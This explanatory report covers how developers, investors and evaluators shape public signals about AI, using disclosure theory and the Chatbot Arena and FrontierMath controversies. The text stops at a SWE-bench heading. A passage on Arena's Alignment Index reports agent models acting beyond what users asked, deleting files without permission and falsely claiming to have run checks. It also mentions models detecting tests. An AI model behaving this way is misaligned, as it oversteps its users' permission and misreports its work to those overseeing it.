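# How interested parties shape public signals about AI progress and risk

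## Public signals about AI and who has a stake in them

A public signal about AI is a published number, ranking, forecast or statement that outsiders use to judge how capable AI is, how fast it is improving or how dangerous it may become. Legislators, officials, investors and voters rely on these signals because they seldom see the internal records of developers (companies that build and release AI models). Many of the people who make, fund or publicise the signals are interested parties, meaning that their money, power or standing depends on what the signals show.

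A single test result can affect funding for a whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-to-text test, run by the Pentagon's research agency, in which the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods. The result helped cause a shortage of research funding that lasted about 25 years. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification test, and funding returned.

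### The signals and how they reach policymakers

Both of those tests were benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds that the tasks and scoring rule must together represent some ability, and that a research community must have adopted them as a shared standard. A score means little if the model can answer from memory, which can happen through contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in its training data. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a related but milder problem, in which developers train on examples that closely resemble the test without copying it.

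Policymakers encounter benchmarks partly through the law. Branford and Kraft note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to benchmark accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the result affects whether a system may go on the market. Officials also read the scores themselves. Tech Brew's *Some researchers are rethinking how to measure AI intelligence* (2025) found HellaSwag, a benchmark that developers often cite at product launches, in a European Commission policy paper. The scores may be weaker evidence than their precision suggests. *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models, so officials often cannot tell whether a difference between two scores is real or due to chance.

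Leaderboards rank models publicly by benchmark score or by users' votes, and ministers usually hear about them through news stories about who has taken first place. Companies publish figures, such as the share of their code that AI writes, in blog posts, securities filings and testimony, and outsiders can rarely recompute them. Forecasts appear in briefings as planning assumptions. Expert surveys give officials a number to quote for what "the field" believes. Open letters reach officials through the press and hearings, and their influence depends heavily on who signed.

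### Who gains, and in which direction

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps how benchmark results travel among six kinds of actor: developers, evaluators (outside organisations that test models), consumers, regulators, funders and the media. Developers see their own internal tests and user data as well as the public scores. Regulators cannot directly observe what a model can do or how well it serves its users, so they act on leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports and press coverage. Funders direct capital toward high scorers, which gives developers a further reason to chase high scores.

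Developers have the most at stake, and they benefit from sending different messages to different audiences. Strong scores attract customers and capital, which gives developers a reason to hype their models. They also gain from reassuring regulators. But they can gain from raising alarm too, because a warning that a model is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more. Smith describes a similar tension in ordinary companies in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Good news raises a company's share price but may attract new competitors, so what the company publishes depends on which audience matters more to it.

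Investors profit from optimism about AI if they own AI shares, and from doubt if they have bet that the shares will fall. *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure* (Gao and Lu, 2024) models an investor who learns something about a firm, takes a position in its stock, publishes, and then closes the position. In the model, the investor always publishes the first piece of evidence, even though the market could not have known it existed. An investor who can bet either way has no standing reason to hide bad news, but has a reason to want the news to move the price.

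Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators may face a conflict when the developers they test also pay them or buy other services from them. Evaluators also compete for attention, and a startling finding attracts more of it than a dull one. The six actors on the map do not include forecasters or advocacy groups, though both matter here. A forecaster who has publicly predicted rapid progress has a reputation that depends on it, and perhaps investments or donations that do too. Alarm helps groups that campaign for tighter rules raise money, while industry-funded groups that resist those rules benefit from reassurance. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) treats companies and political campaigners in one framework because both can learn what a listener cares about and choose which facts to disclose accordingly. It shows that this sometimes benefits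 the listener too.

Governments are an audience for these signals and also have a stake in them. A ministry that wants to attract investment gains from hype about the domestic industry, and a ministry that wants a larger budget may gain from alarm about a foreign industry. A government that has promised light regulation would rather hear that the risks are small.

### The levers

An interested party can shape a signal without making a false statement. Six methods recur:

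- Choosing what is measured. Whoever picks the task, the metric or the survey question settles part of the result before anyone collects data.
- Paying for the measurement, whether by commissioning a benchmark, paying to enter it or hiring the evaluator. Dave and colleagues compare the position of a paid evaluator with that of credit-rating agencies before 2008, whose fees came from the issuers of the securities they rated. A sponsor may also learn what a test contains before its competitors do.
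- Controlling access. A developer decides which evaluators may test a model, which version they get, for how long and with which records. An evaluator who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be tactful.
- Selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable results and keeping the others private. One form of it is best-of-N: a developer tests N versions and reports only the highest score, as Meta did after privately testing 27 variants on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena. If every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, one version averages 0.5 and the best of four averages 0.8, though nobody has improved anything.
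- Redaction. Some contracts let a developer remove non-public information from an evaluator's report. The practice is familiar elsewhere: Smith cites research showing that American companies frequently black out parts of the contracts they have to file with the securities regulator.
- Promotion. Money and reach help decide which of many true figures the public hears about. Branford and Kraft call benchmarks "an important lever for marketing".

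The first lever can distort a signal even when nobody intends it to. Dave and colleagues turned their map into a simulation in which language models played developers, funders and a regulator. The simulated benchmarks put more weight on reasoning and coding than consumers did. Developers learned that investing in what the benchmarks rewarded raised scores faster than investing in what consumers needed, and a gap opened between published scores and users' satisfaction. Keeping test questions private, a common defence, narrowed the gap on ten of thirteen simulated benchmarks but widened it on three, where the private questions happened to reward skills in which developers were already strong. When developers could pay for extra submissions, the gap widened slightly in both paired runs, which are too few to establish the size of any effect. Dave and colleagues offer these results as a source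 of hypotheses, not as predictions about real markets.

### What silence reveals

The theory of selective disclosure is well developed. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a hypothetical share offering at which the firm's officers present audited accounts, an earnings forecast reviewed by prestigious bankers and an impressive demonstration of new technology. Even if everything they present is true, the investor still has to decide what to infer about what they left out.

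Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an answer in 1981, which was to assume the worst. In Milgrom's version, *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He may report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and the buyer takes his motives into account. Milgrom also meant the model to cover a regulated firm facing its regulator.

*Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) works through the logic of disclosure using a firm's value, and the same arithmetic applies to a safety test. Suppose a developer has tested its model and the score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer can publish the true score or stay silent, and it wants the regulator to think as well of the model as possible. If no developer published, the regulator would assume the average, 0.5, so any developer with a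 higher score would do better to publish. Once they do, only developers with scores below 0.5 stay silent, and the regulator lowers its assumption to 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 then publish too, the assumption falls to 0.125, and so on. The process can stop only at a score that equals the average of all the scores below it, and the only such score is 0. Economists call this unravelling, in which everyone discloses because the audience takes silence to mean the worst possible result.

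Jiang states that the result holds only if the audience knows that the party has the information and disclosure costs nothing. Milgrom acknowledged how strong the first condition is in his own model, where the buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know," but few readers of an AI announcement can verify such a claim.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information even when releasing it would do the business itself no harm. One explanation is that outsiders may not know whether the managers have any information to release. Let *p* be the probability that a developer never ran the test. An untested developer has to stay silent, and a tested one can hide behind it. In Jiang's presentation of the model, developers publish scores above a threshold *y* and conceal the rest, where *y* solves

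$$p(\mu - y) = (1-p)\int_0^y F(x)\,dx$$

Here μ is the average score and *F(x)* is the share of scores below *x*. If all scores are equally likely and there is a one-in-four chance that no test took place, *y* is 1/3. A quarter of all developers are silent because they never tested, and their models average 1/2. Another quarter (a third of the three-quarters who did test) are silent because they scored below 1/3, and their models average 1/6. The regulator cannot tell the two groups apart, so it assumes their combined average, which is 1/3. It therefore treats a model that scored 0.05 as if it had scored 0.33, and on average it underrates the models of developers who had nothing to report.

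When all scores are equally likely, the equation reduces to *y* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*), so even a 1% chance that no test took place lets a developer withhold roughly the bottom 9% of scores. Anything that shows readers which tests a developer ran lowers *p* and forces the developer to disclose more of its bad results.

Best-of-N reporting, in which a developer tests several versions and reports only the best result, fits the same theory. Milgrom considered a salesman who can report only a few of his data points, and found an equilibrium in which he reports the best ones. The buyer knows how many data points exist, so he corrects for the selection by assuming that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A reader who does not know whether a developer tested two versions or twenty cannot make that correction. Milgrom suggested that it would be promising to study the case where the buyer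 cannot verify the number of data points, but left it for others.

If the second condition fails, a developer can safely stay silent for a different reason. When publishing a result would harm the developer, for example by revealing a commercial secret, it publishes only results good enough to make up for the loss. In the example above, a loss of 0.1 keeps every score below 0.2 private, even if everyone knows that the test took place. This secrecy can be legitimate, but it still hides the bad scores.

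Readers also trust silence more than they should in theory. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A policymaker who reads one company's announcement about one model gets very little such feedback.

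### Statements against interest and conflicts of interest

How far a statement should move a reader depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it if it is true than if it is false. Milgrom's formal definition of favourable news uses the same kind of ratio. Suppose a developer would announce a passed safety test nine times in ten when its model is safe and six times in ten when it is not, because it can usually find some test that the model passes. A reader who began at even odds that the model is safe should move only to 60%. Suppose instead that the developer announces that its model broke out of a test environment. It might admit this half the time when it had happened, and perhaps one time in a hundred it would make the claim when it had not. A reader who began at even odds should move to 98%. These figures are invented, but they show why an admission against the speaker's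 interest is stronger evidence than a boast.

It is often hard to know what a speaker's interest is. If a frightening story about an AI model attracts investors, the one-in-a-hundred figure is too low and the admission is weaker evidence. Smith observes that company managers disclose bad news more often than models like these can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out late. An admission made for either reason serves the speaker's longer-term interest. It may well be true, but it is weaker evidence than an admission that goes against the speaker's interest.

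A conflict of interest is a tie that a reasonable outsider would expect to bias a judgement, whether or not it did. It is a reason to give a claim less weight, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. If the developer in the example would have announced a pass regardless of the result, its announcement carries no information, so the reader should stay at even odds rather than conclude that the model failed. A source with a conflict can also be truthful. Milgrom's salesman, for example, has an obvious conflict of interest, but everything he reports is true.

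Branford and Kraft come close to overlooking this distinction. They urge scepticism about claims of human-like reasoning because the people who profit most from such claims also claim to know the research best, and they think it "plausible and necessary to assume" an economic or political motive for overselling. Such a motive is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but it does not show that any particular score is wrong, and they concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. Finding out whether a score is wrong requires rerunning the test or learning what else the developer tried. Dave and colleagues point out that mandatory disclosure and independent audit serve this purpose in clinical trials.

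## Chatbot Arena and private testing by the companies it ranks

Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard on which Meta privately tested 27 variants, ranks AI models by asking members of the public which of two answers they prefer. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders turned it into a company, LMArena, in 2025 and shortened the name to Arena in January 2026. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* credits the leaderboard with "influencing funding, launches, and PR cycles".

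### How votes become a score

A visitor to the site types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The Arena calls each comparison a battle.

Simply counting wins would favour models that had met weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks chess players and sports teams. It gives each AI model *i* a strength π, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

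$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

A model with strength 3 should therefore win 3/(3 + 2), or 60%, of its battles against a model with strength 2. The Arena's software finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes, then converts them to a points scale borrowed from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead gives a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64%, so users still prefer the lower-ranked model's answer more than a third of the time.

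The method can compare two models that have never been paired in a battle, as long as they have opponents in common. It relies on the battles being a fair sample of what each model can do, on users' questions staying broadly similar over time, and on a chain of battles linking every model to every other.

### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had an Arena score of 1417, which ranked second. The score came from an unreleased version that Meta called an experimental chat version. The Arena also tested the version that people could download, which ranked 32nd, according to press reports that month.

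In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the released version to the ranking and promised to update its rules.

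Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI and so competes with the Arena, gives an example of what the customised model had learned. When asked what time it was, the model replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but never gave the time. Surge also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. A competitor's opinion of 500 votes is weak evidence about the ranking as a whole, but the Arena takes seriously the underlying worry that voters reward style over accuracy. In July 2026 Arena launched a separate leaderboard that also takes factual accuracy into account.

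The score of 1417 probably reflected how much voters liked the customised model, and nobody has shown that it was false. However, the public could not use that model.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader criticism, combining records of two million battles covering 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the thirteen researchers work for Cohere, whose models the Arena ranks, so the group has its own stake. They explain that the project grew out of a grievance in 2024, when Cohere noticed that one of its models was appearing in fewer battles than its rivals' models. When they asked the Arena about it, they learned that some developers were testing several variants in private.

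Most of their data came from public records, which don't show private testing because the Arena removes private models from the data it releases. So the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the website between January and March 2025. To find out who owned an anonymous model, they asked it, and accepted the answer if it kept naming the same company. They concede that this can misattribute some models. With this method they counted 27 variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from any academic laboratory. Adding the Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43.

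The three months included Meta's launch, so other companies may have tested just as heavily at other times. Private testing was common. In its second-anniversary post that April, LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. LMArena disputed several of the paper's numbers in its reply, but not the figure of 27.

Developers also benefit from appearing in more battles, because a company that runs its own model receives every prompt that users send to that model. Singh and colleagues found that the most used Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's maximum was 3.3%. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% was spread across 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Private variants bring in more data. When Cohere ran three variants instead of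 one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

To test whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena, with another AI model as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time against a fixed opponent. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on Arena data improved their answers to Arena-style questions but not their general knowledge. Some of the benefit may come from repeated prompts, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

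The paper's last complaint is about retired models. The Arena's code listed 47 as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles. This was true of about 88% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones, a smaller gap than the paper's tone suggests.

Retiring models matters because users' questions change. English prompts fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025, and a model that left early keeps a score earned mostly on English questions. In a simulation with four invented models and a shifting mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the position of all four. In another, with seven models, limiting which models were compared with each other put four of them in the wrong order. These simulations show that removals can distort a Bradley-Terry ranking, but they don't measure how much removals distorted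 the Arena's. The researchers did not examine deliberate vote rigging, although people now bet on the ranking.

### The best of 27

Suppose a developer submits 27 variants that are all equally good. Their measured scores will still differ, because different users with different questions happen to vote on each one. The standard error, σ, is the typical size of that luck. If the luck follows a normal distribution, the chance that any one variant scores less than two standard errors above its true level is 0.9772. The chance that all 27 do is 0.9772 multiplied by itself 27 times, or about 0.54. In the remaining 46% of cases, at least one variant beats its true level by more than two standard errors. Averaging over all the possibilities gives the expected best score, where *R* is the true score and φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution:

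$$E[\text{best of 27}] = R + \sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 27\,z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{26}\,dz \approx R + 2\sigma$$

How many points that adds depends on the number of votes. In a small version of the experiment on the live site, Cohere submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names without telling the Arena that they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069. Four models from other companies or laboratories scored between them, so luck alone could have moved the model past all four. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 22 points by chance.

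LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two margins of error overlap, so there is no evidence that the two copies performed differently. This is correct but doesn't address the criticism. Everyone agrees that the copies were equally good, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still have moved up the table.

The Arena's better objection is that private testing raises scores only slightly. It calculates that a developer testing 50 variants gains about 11 points once each variant has 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard errors above their true score, so the Arena's figure implies a standard error of about 5 points. Testing 27 variants would then add about 10 points. A ten-point lead means winning 51.4% of battles instead of 50%. No user would notice that difference, but it can decide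 which model ranks first when the leaders are close.

Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains. In the main text, 20 variants add about 50 points, but in a summary of the same simulation, just 10 variants add about 100, and the paper does not reconcile the two. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena objects that the gain depends entirely on how widely the researchers spread the variants' scores. It also argues that the simulation mixes up choosing a lucky variant with choosing a better one, and that helping developers find their best model is "part of a benchmark's job".

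The 100-point figure should be dropped. But choosing a better variant is more harmful than the note suggests, because a variant that is better at pleasing Arena voters may not be better at anything else. In its second live test, Cohere submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly stronger on different benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, a difference of a little over two standard errors and so probably not just luck. Nine other models scored between them, so Cohere could have climbed nine places by picking the version that suited the Arena's users. Meta's customised Maverick looks like a much stronger case of the same thing.

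If a developer releases the same variant it tested, the part of its score that came from luck shrinks as new users vote, because their votes carry no selection bias. Pooling 3,000 old votes that carry a ten-point bonus with 2,000 new ones leaves a bonus of about 6 points, and pooling them with 27,000 new ones leaves 1 point. A model tuned to voters' tastes, however, keeps its advantage as votes accumulate.

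### The Arena's other answers, and its rules now

LMArena also denied having an "unstated policy" of letting favoured companies test privately. It cited rules that LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the leaderboard, had published in March 2024. Those rules limited the public ranking to models that outsiders could use. But in the same reply, LMArena promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules were unclear on this.

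Whether the Arena favoured large companies is harder to settle. The Arena said any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues suspected only some developers knew they could ask. Both accounts may be true, because an offer open to everyone still mainly helps companies that know about it and have dozens of variants to test.

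Two of the Arena's corrections concern how people quote the paper. It complained that the researchers had put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, so the two sides hardly disagree about the data. The Arena was also right that the 112% gain from training on its data (from 23.5% to 49.9%) was measured on ArenaHard with an AI judge. Nobody has shown a gain of that size among the Arena's human voters.

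The Arena first responded to criticism of selective disclosure by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. This disappointed Willison, because a company that tests dozens of models and releases the one with the highest score has still chosen which score is published. The Llama 4 ranking, three weeks earlier, had not met the Arena's standard.

The researchers made five recommendations. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopt one of them clearly:

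| Recommendation in 2025 | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score permanently | The developer receives results for unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire open and proprietary models in equal proportion | The Arena reserves the right to retire models and sets no proportions |
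| Direct battles to the models whose scores are least certain | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience |
| List every retired model | The Arena keeps a public list |

If a developer tested a model privately before releasing it, the Arena now also labels the score "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. This removes most of the luck from the score, although the rule no longer specifies the 2,000 fresh votes that the Arena proposed in 2025. A developer that wants a ranking for a model available early on the Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, as Maverick did before this rule existed, the Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test it again.

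It is less clear how sampling has changed. The April version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), said that new and leading models might get extra battles. The current version permits sampling adjustments but does not give that example. Arena says it reweights votes so that extra battles do not bias the scores. Reweighting protects the ranking, but a company whose models appear more often still collects more data.

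Readers still cannot see how many variants a company tried, so they cannot correct for the selection as Milgrom's buyer could. A reader who knew that a model was the best of 27 variants could subtract two standard errors from its early score. Readers can tell from the "preliminary" label that they should treat the score with caution, but not how much to discount it.

### Selling evaluations to the companies on the list

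When the dispute began, the Arena had no commercial product. In May 2025 LMArena announced $100 million in initial funding and promised to remain "neutral, open" and led by its community. In September it launched AI Evaluations, a service that sells model developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with the Arena's users.

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the service's annualised revenue, the recent rate of sales projected over a full year, rose from $30 million around the turn of the year to $100 million by June 2026. The chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use, so the income does not recur automatically as a subscription would. Sacra, an investment research firm, notes that this ties the Arena's growth to how actively AI companies test and release models. A strict limit on testing, which was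 a question of fairness in 2025, might now also cost the Arena money.

On October 8, 2026 the Arena announced that it had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors. Both have backed companies that the Arena ranks. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025. These are conflicts of interest in the sense used earlier, but no public evidence shows that an investor or a customer has changed a model's ranking.

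The same day, the Arena began publishing a signal about risk as well as ability. Its Alignment Index compares how 27 models behaved in 90,000 sessions in which they worked as agents for real users. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the index tracks whether models do things the user did not ask for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Arena lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. It says newer generations behave better, though even leading models still delete files without permission and claim to have run checks they never ran.

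A high ranking on this index could reassure regulators as well as attract customers, so the Arena's independence matters even more. According to IT之家's report on the funding announcement, the Arena argued that fixed tests stop working once models detect that they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. The argument is reasonable, but it also promotes the Arena's own method.

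The company's founders say they offer "structural neutrality". TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), which summarises an interview, describes a business that presents itself as separate from the laboratories it evaluates. Much of the structure is real. Users vote without knowing which company made which answer, and Arena has published its ranking software. Under Arena's current rules, a developer cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun, so a bad result for a released product should become public. Arena also has a commercial reason to be honest, because businesses would have little use for a ranking they believed someone had bought, although credit-rating agencies relied on a similar argument before 2008 and it did not protect them.

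These safeguards mostly make the Arena neutral between developers, but private testing can still favor developers over the public. If OpenAI, Google and Meta can all test as many variants as they like and keep the failures private, the Arena is treating them equally, but readers of the ranking know less than any of them. The Arena says that anyone can audit its leaderboard using the data it releases. When Singh and colleagues tried, they found that the data left out the battles involving private models, so an outsider could check how a published score was calculated but couldn't learn how many other scores the company had seen first.

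## FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, two tests OpenAI paid for or built

The Arena sells services to the companies it ranks, but it owns its ranking. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has had more direct control over two other public signals. It paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and owns most of the questions. It also built SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard coding test, and 18 months later told people to stop using it.

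### FrontierMath and its unnamed sponsor

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch kept them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. The best models of the time solved no more than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%.

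On the same day, Epoch posted a fifth version of its FrontierMath paper, the first to include thanks to OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The paper did not mention what OpenAI had received in return. In January, a contractor on the project complained online that Epoch had withheld information from the mathematicians (Fortune, 2025). Epoch then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

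OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the questions. (A holdout set is test questions kept from developers so that someone else can check a score.) Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to publicly name OpenAI as the sponsor. Epoch asked for that permission before the November launch but got it only shortly before the o3 announcement, so for six weeks the public took FrontierMath for an independent test.

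The contributing mathematicians knew little more. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract barred Epoch from revealing who was paying or that OpenAI could see the data. Epoch later said it could have told contributors that *an* AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are compatible, but the second makes Epoch look worse, because it means Epoch could have warned everyone without naming OpenAI. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged that it had told only the contributors who explicitly asked. According to the contractor's complaint, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the others believed that only Epoch would use their work.

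OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Besiroglu pointed to the holdout set as a further safeguard, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said Epoch was still developing it. So when OpenAI announced 25.2%, nobody could check the score on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. Glazer believed the figure was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it.

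### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch published its own test of it on April 18 (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The released model scored about 10%.

Epoch had no part in OpenAI's test runs and could only suggest reasons for the gap. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it lists a more powerful scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and organise its attempts), more computing time per problem, and a different set of problems. OpenAI used 180 problems from the November 2024 version, and Epoch used 290 from a later one.

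The change of problems probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the later set included all 180 of those problems, and the model failed all 110 new ones, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 16%.

The rest probably came from the model and its computing time. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, saw a similar drop. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December version scored 76%, or 88% with the limits on computing lifted, while the released version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the two were different models and that customers could not buy the amount of computing used in December.

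OpenAI had partly disclosed this. Its research chief said at the launch that the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the announcement also included a second score of 10% or less. But headlines reported the higher score, and four months later OpenAI used the name o3 for a weaker model.

### The evidence on cheating

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath, and the drop to 10% isn't evidence of it either. A model that had memorised the answers could repeat them with little computing time, so a score that falls when computing time falls looks more like real problem-solving. But this is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't train on the test, because the model changed as well as the computing time.

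OpenAI also denied it. The forum user bruce collected the replies, including one from an OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, who said the company downloaded FrontierMath long after it had frozen o3's training data. McAleese added that OpenAI looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. The second claim matters because a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping whatever raises the score. The verbal promise, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed McAleese's account, and it covers only o3 and its predecessor, o1.

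A later holdout set provides better evidence. OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, an expansion of 50 research-level problems, two of which are public. Of the other 48, OpenAI had the solutions to 28 and Epoch withheld 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the withheld set. The model therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the 28 for which OpenAI had solutions. If access made no difference, at least five of the eight would fall in the withheld set by chance about 18% of the time, so the higher score on withheld problems means little. A model that had memorised the 28 solutions would have solved far more than three of those problems, but access may still have given a small advantage.

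OpenAI's 25.2% was most likely a real result under unusually generous conditions. But the arrangement put rivals at a disadvantage, because none of them could study the problems as OpenAI could. It also made even an honest high score from OpenAI less convincing than it would have been if someone else had owned the test. Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models".

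### Epoch's apology and its corrections

Besiroglu apologised and said Epoch "should have pushed harder" for openness, especially with the mathematicians. In June 2025 Epoch promised to own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them, tell all contributors who was paying and name the funders at launch. Epoch now states on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI funded the work and "has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark", and links to a fuller conflict-of-interest statement.

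Other developers have also paid Epoch. In July 2025 xAI paid it to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, and Epoch published the score, the payment and the technical faults that affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch says it signed no confidentiality agreement and would have published any result. Publishing a paying client's poor score is some evidence that Epoch is independent, but one case doesn't prove it.

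Errors in the problems themselves were a bigger fault, with no obvious connection to the benchmark's sponsor. In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and human checks then found a higher share. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version of June 12 corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that scores generally rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. So for 19 months the test had made models look weaker than they were, without much favouring any one company.

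The errors could also help settle the question of memorisation. If a model gave the same wrong answer as Epoch's key, that would suggest it had learnt the key rather than worked out the problem. Epoch could compare the old answers of OpenAI's models with those of rival models on these problems.

By September 2026, the corrected Tier 4 left little room to measure further progress. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed the score it listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 twice after publication, from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Those percentages correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers, so Astra's lead grew from four problems to eight, then fell to six.

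OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates. Some of its other changes helped Anthropic, and it lowered and then restored its own older model's score on the same test, so the record doesn't show a consistent attempt to make rivals look bad. But it does show how much a developer's choices can affect a comparison. On a different test, ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set.

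### How SWE-bench Verified became the standard coding test

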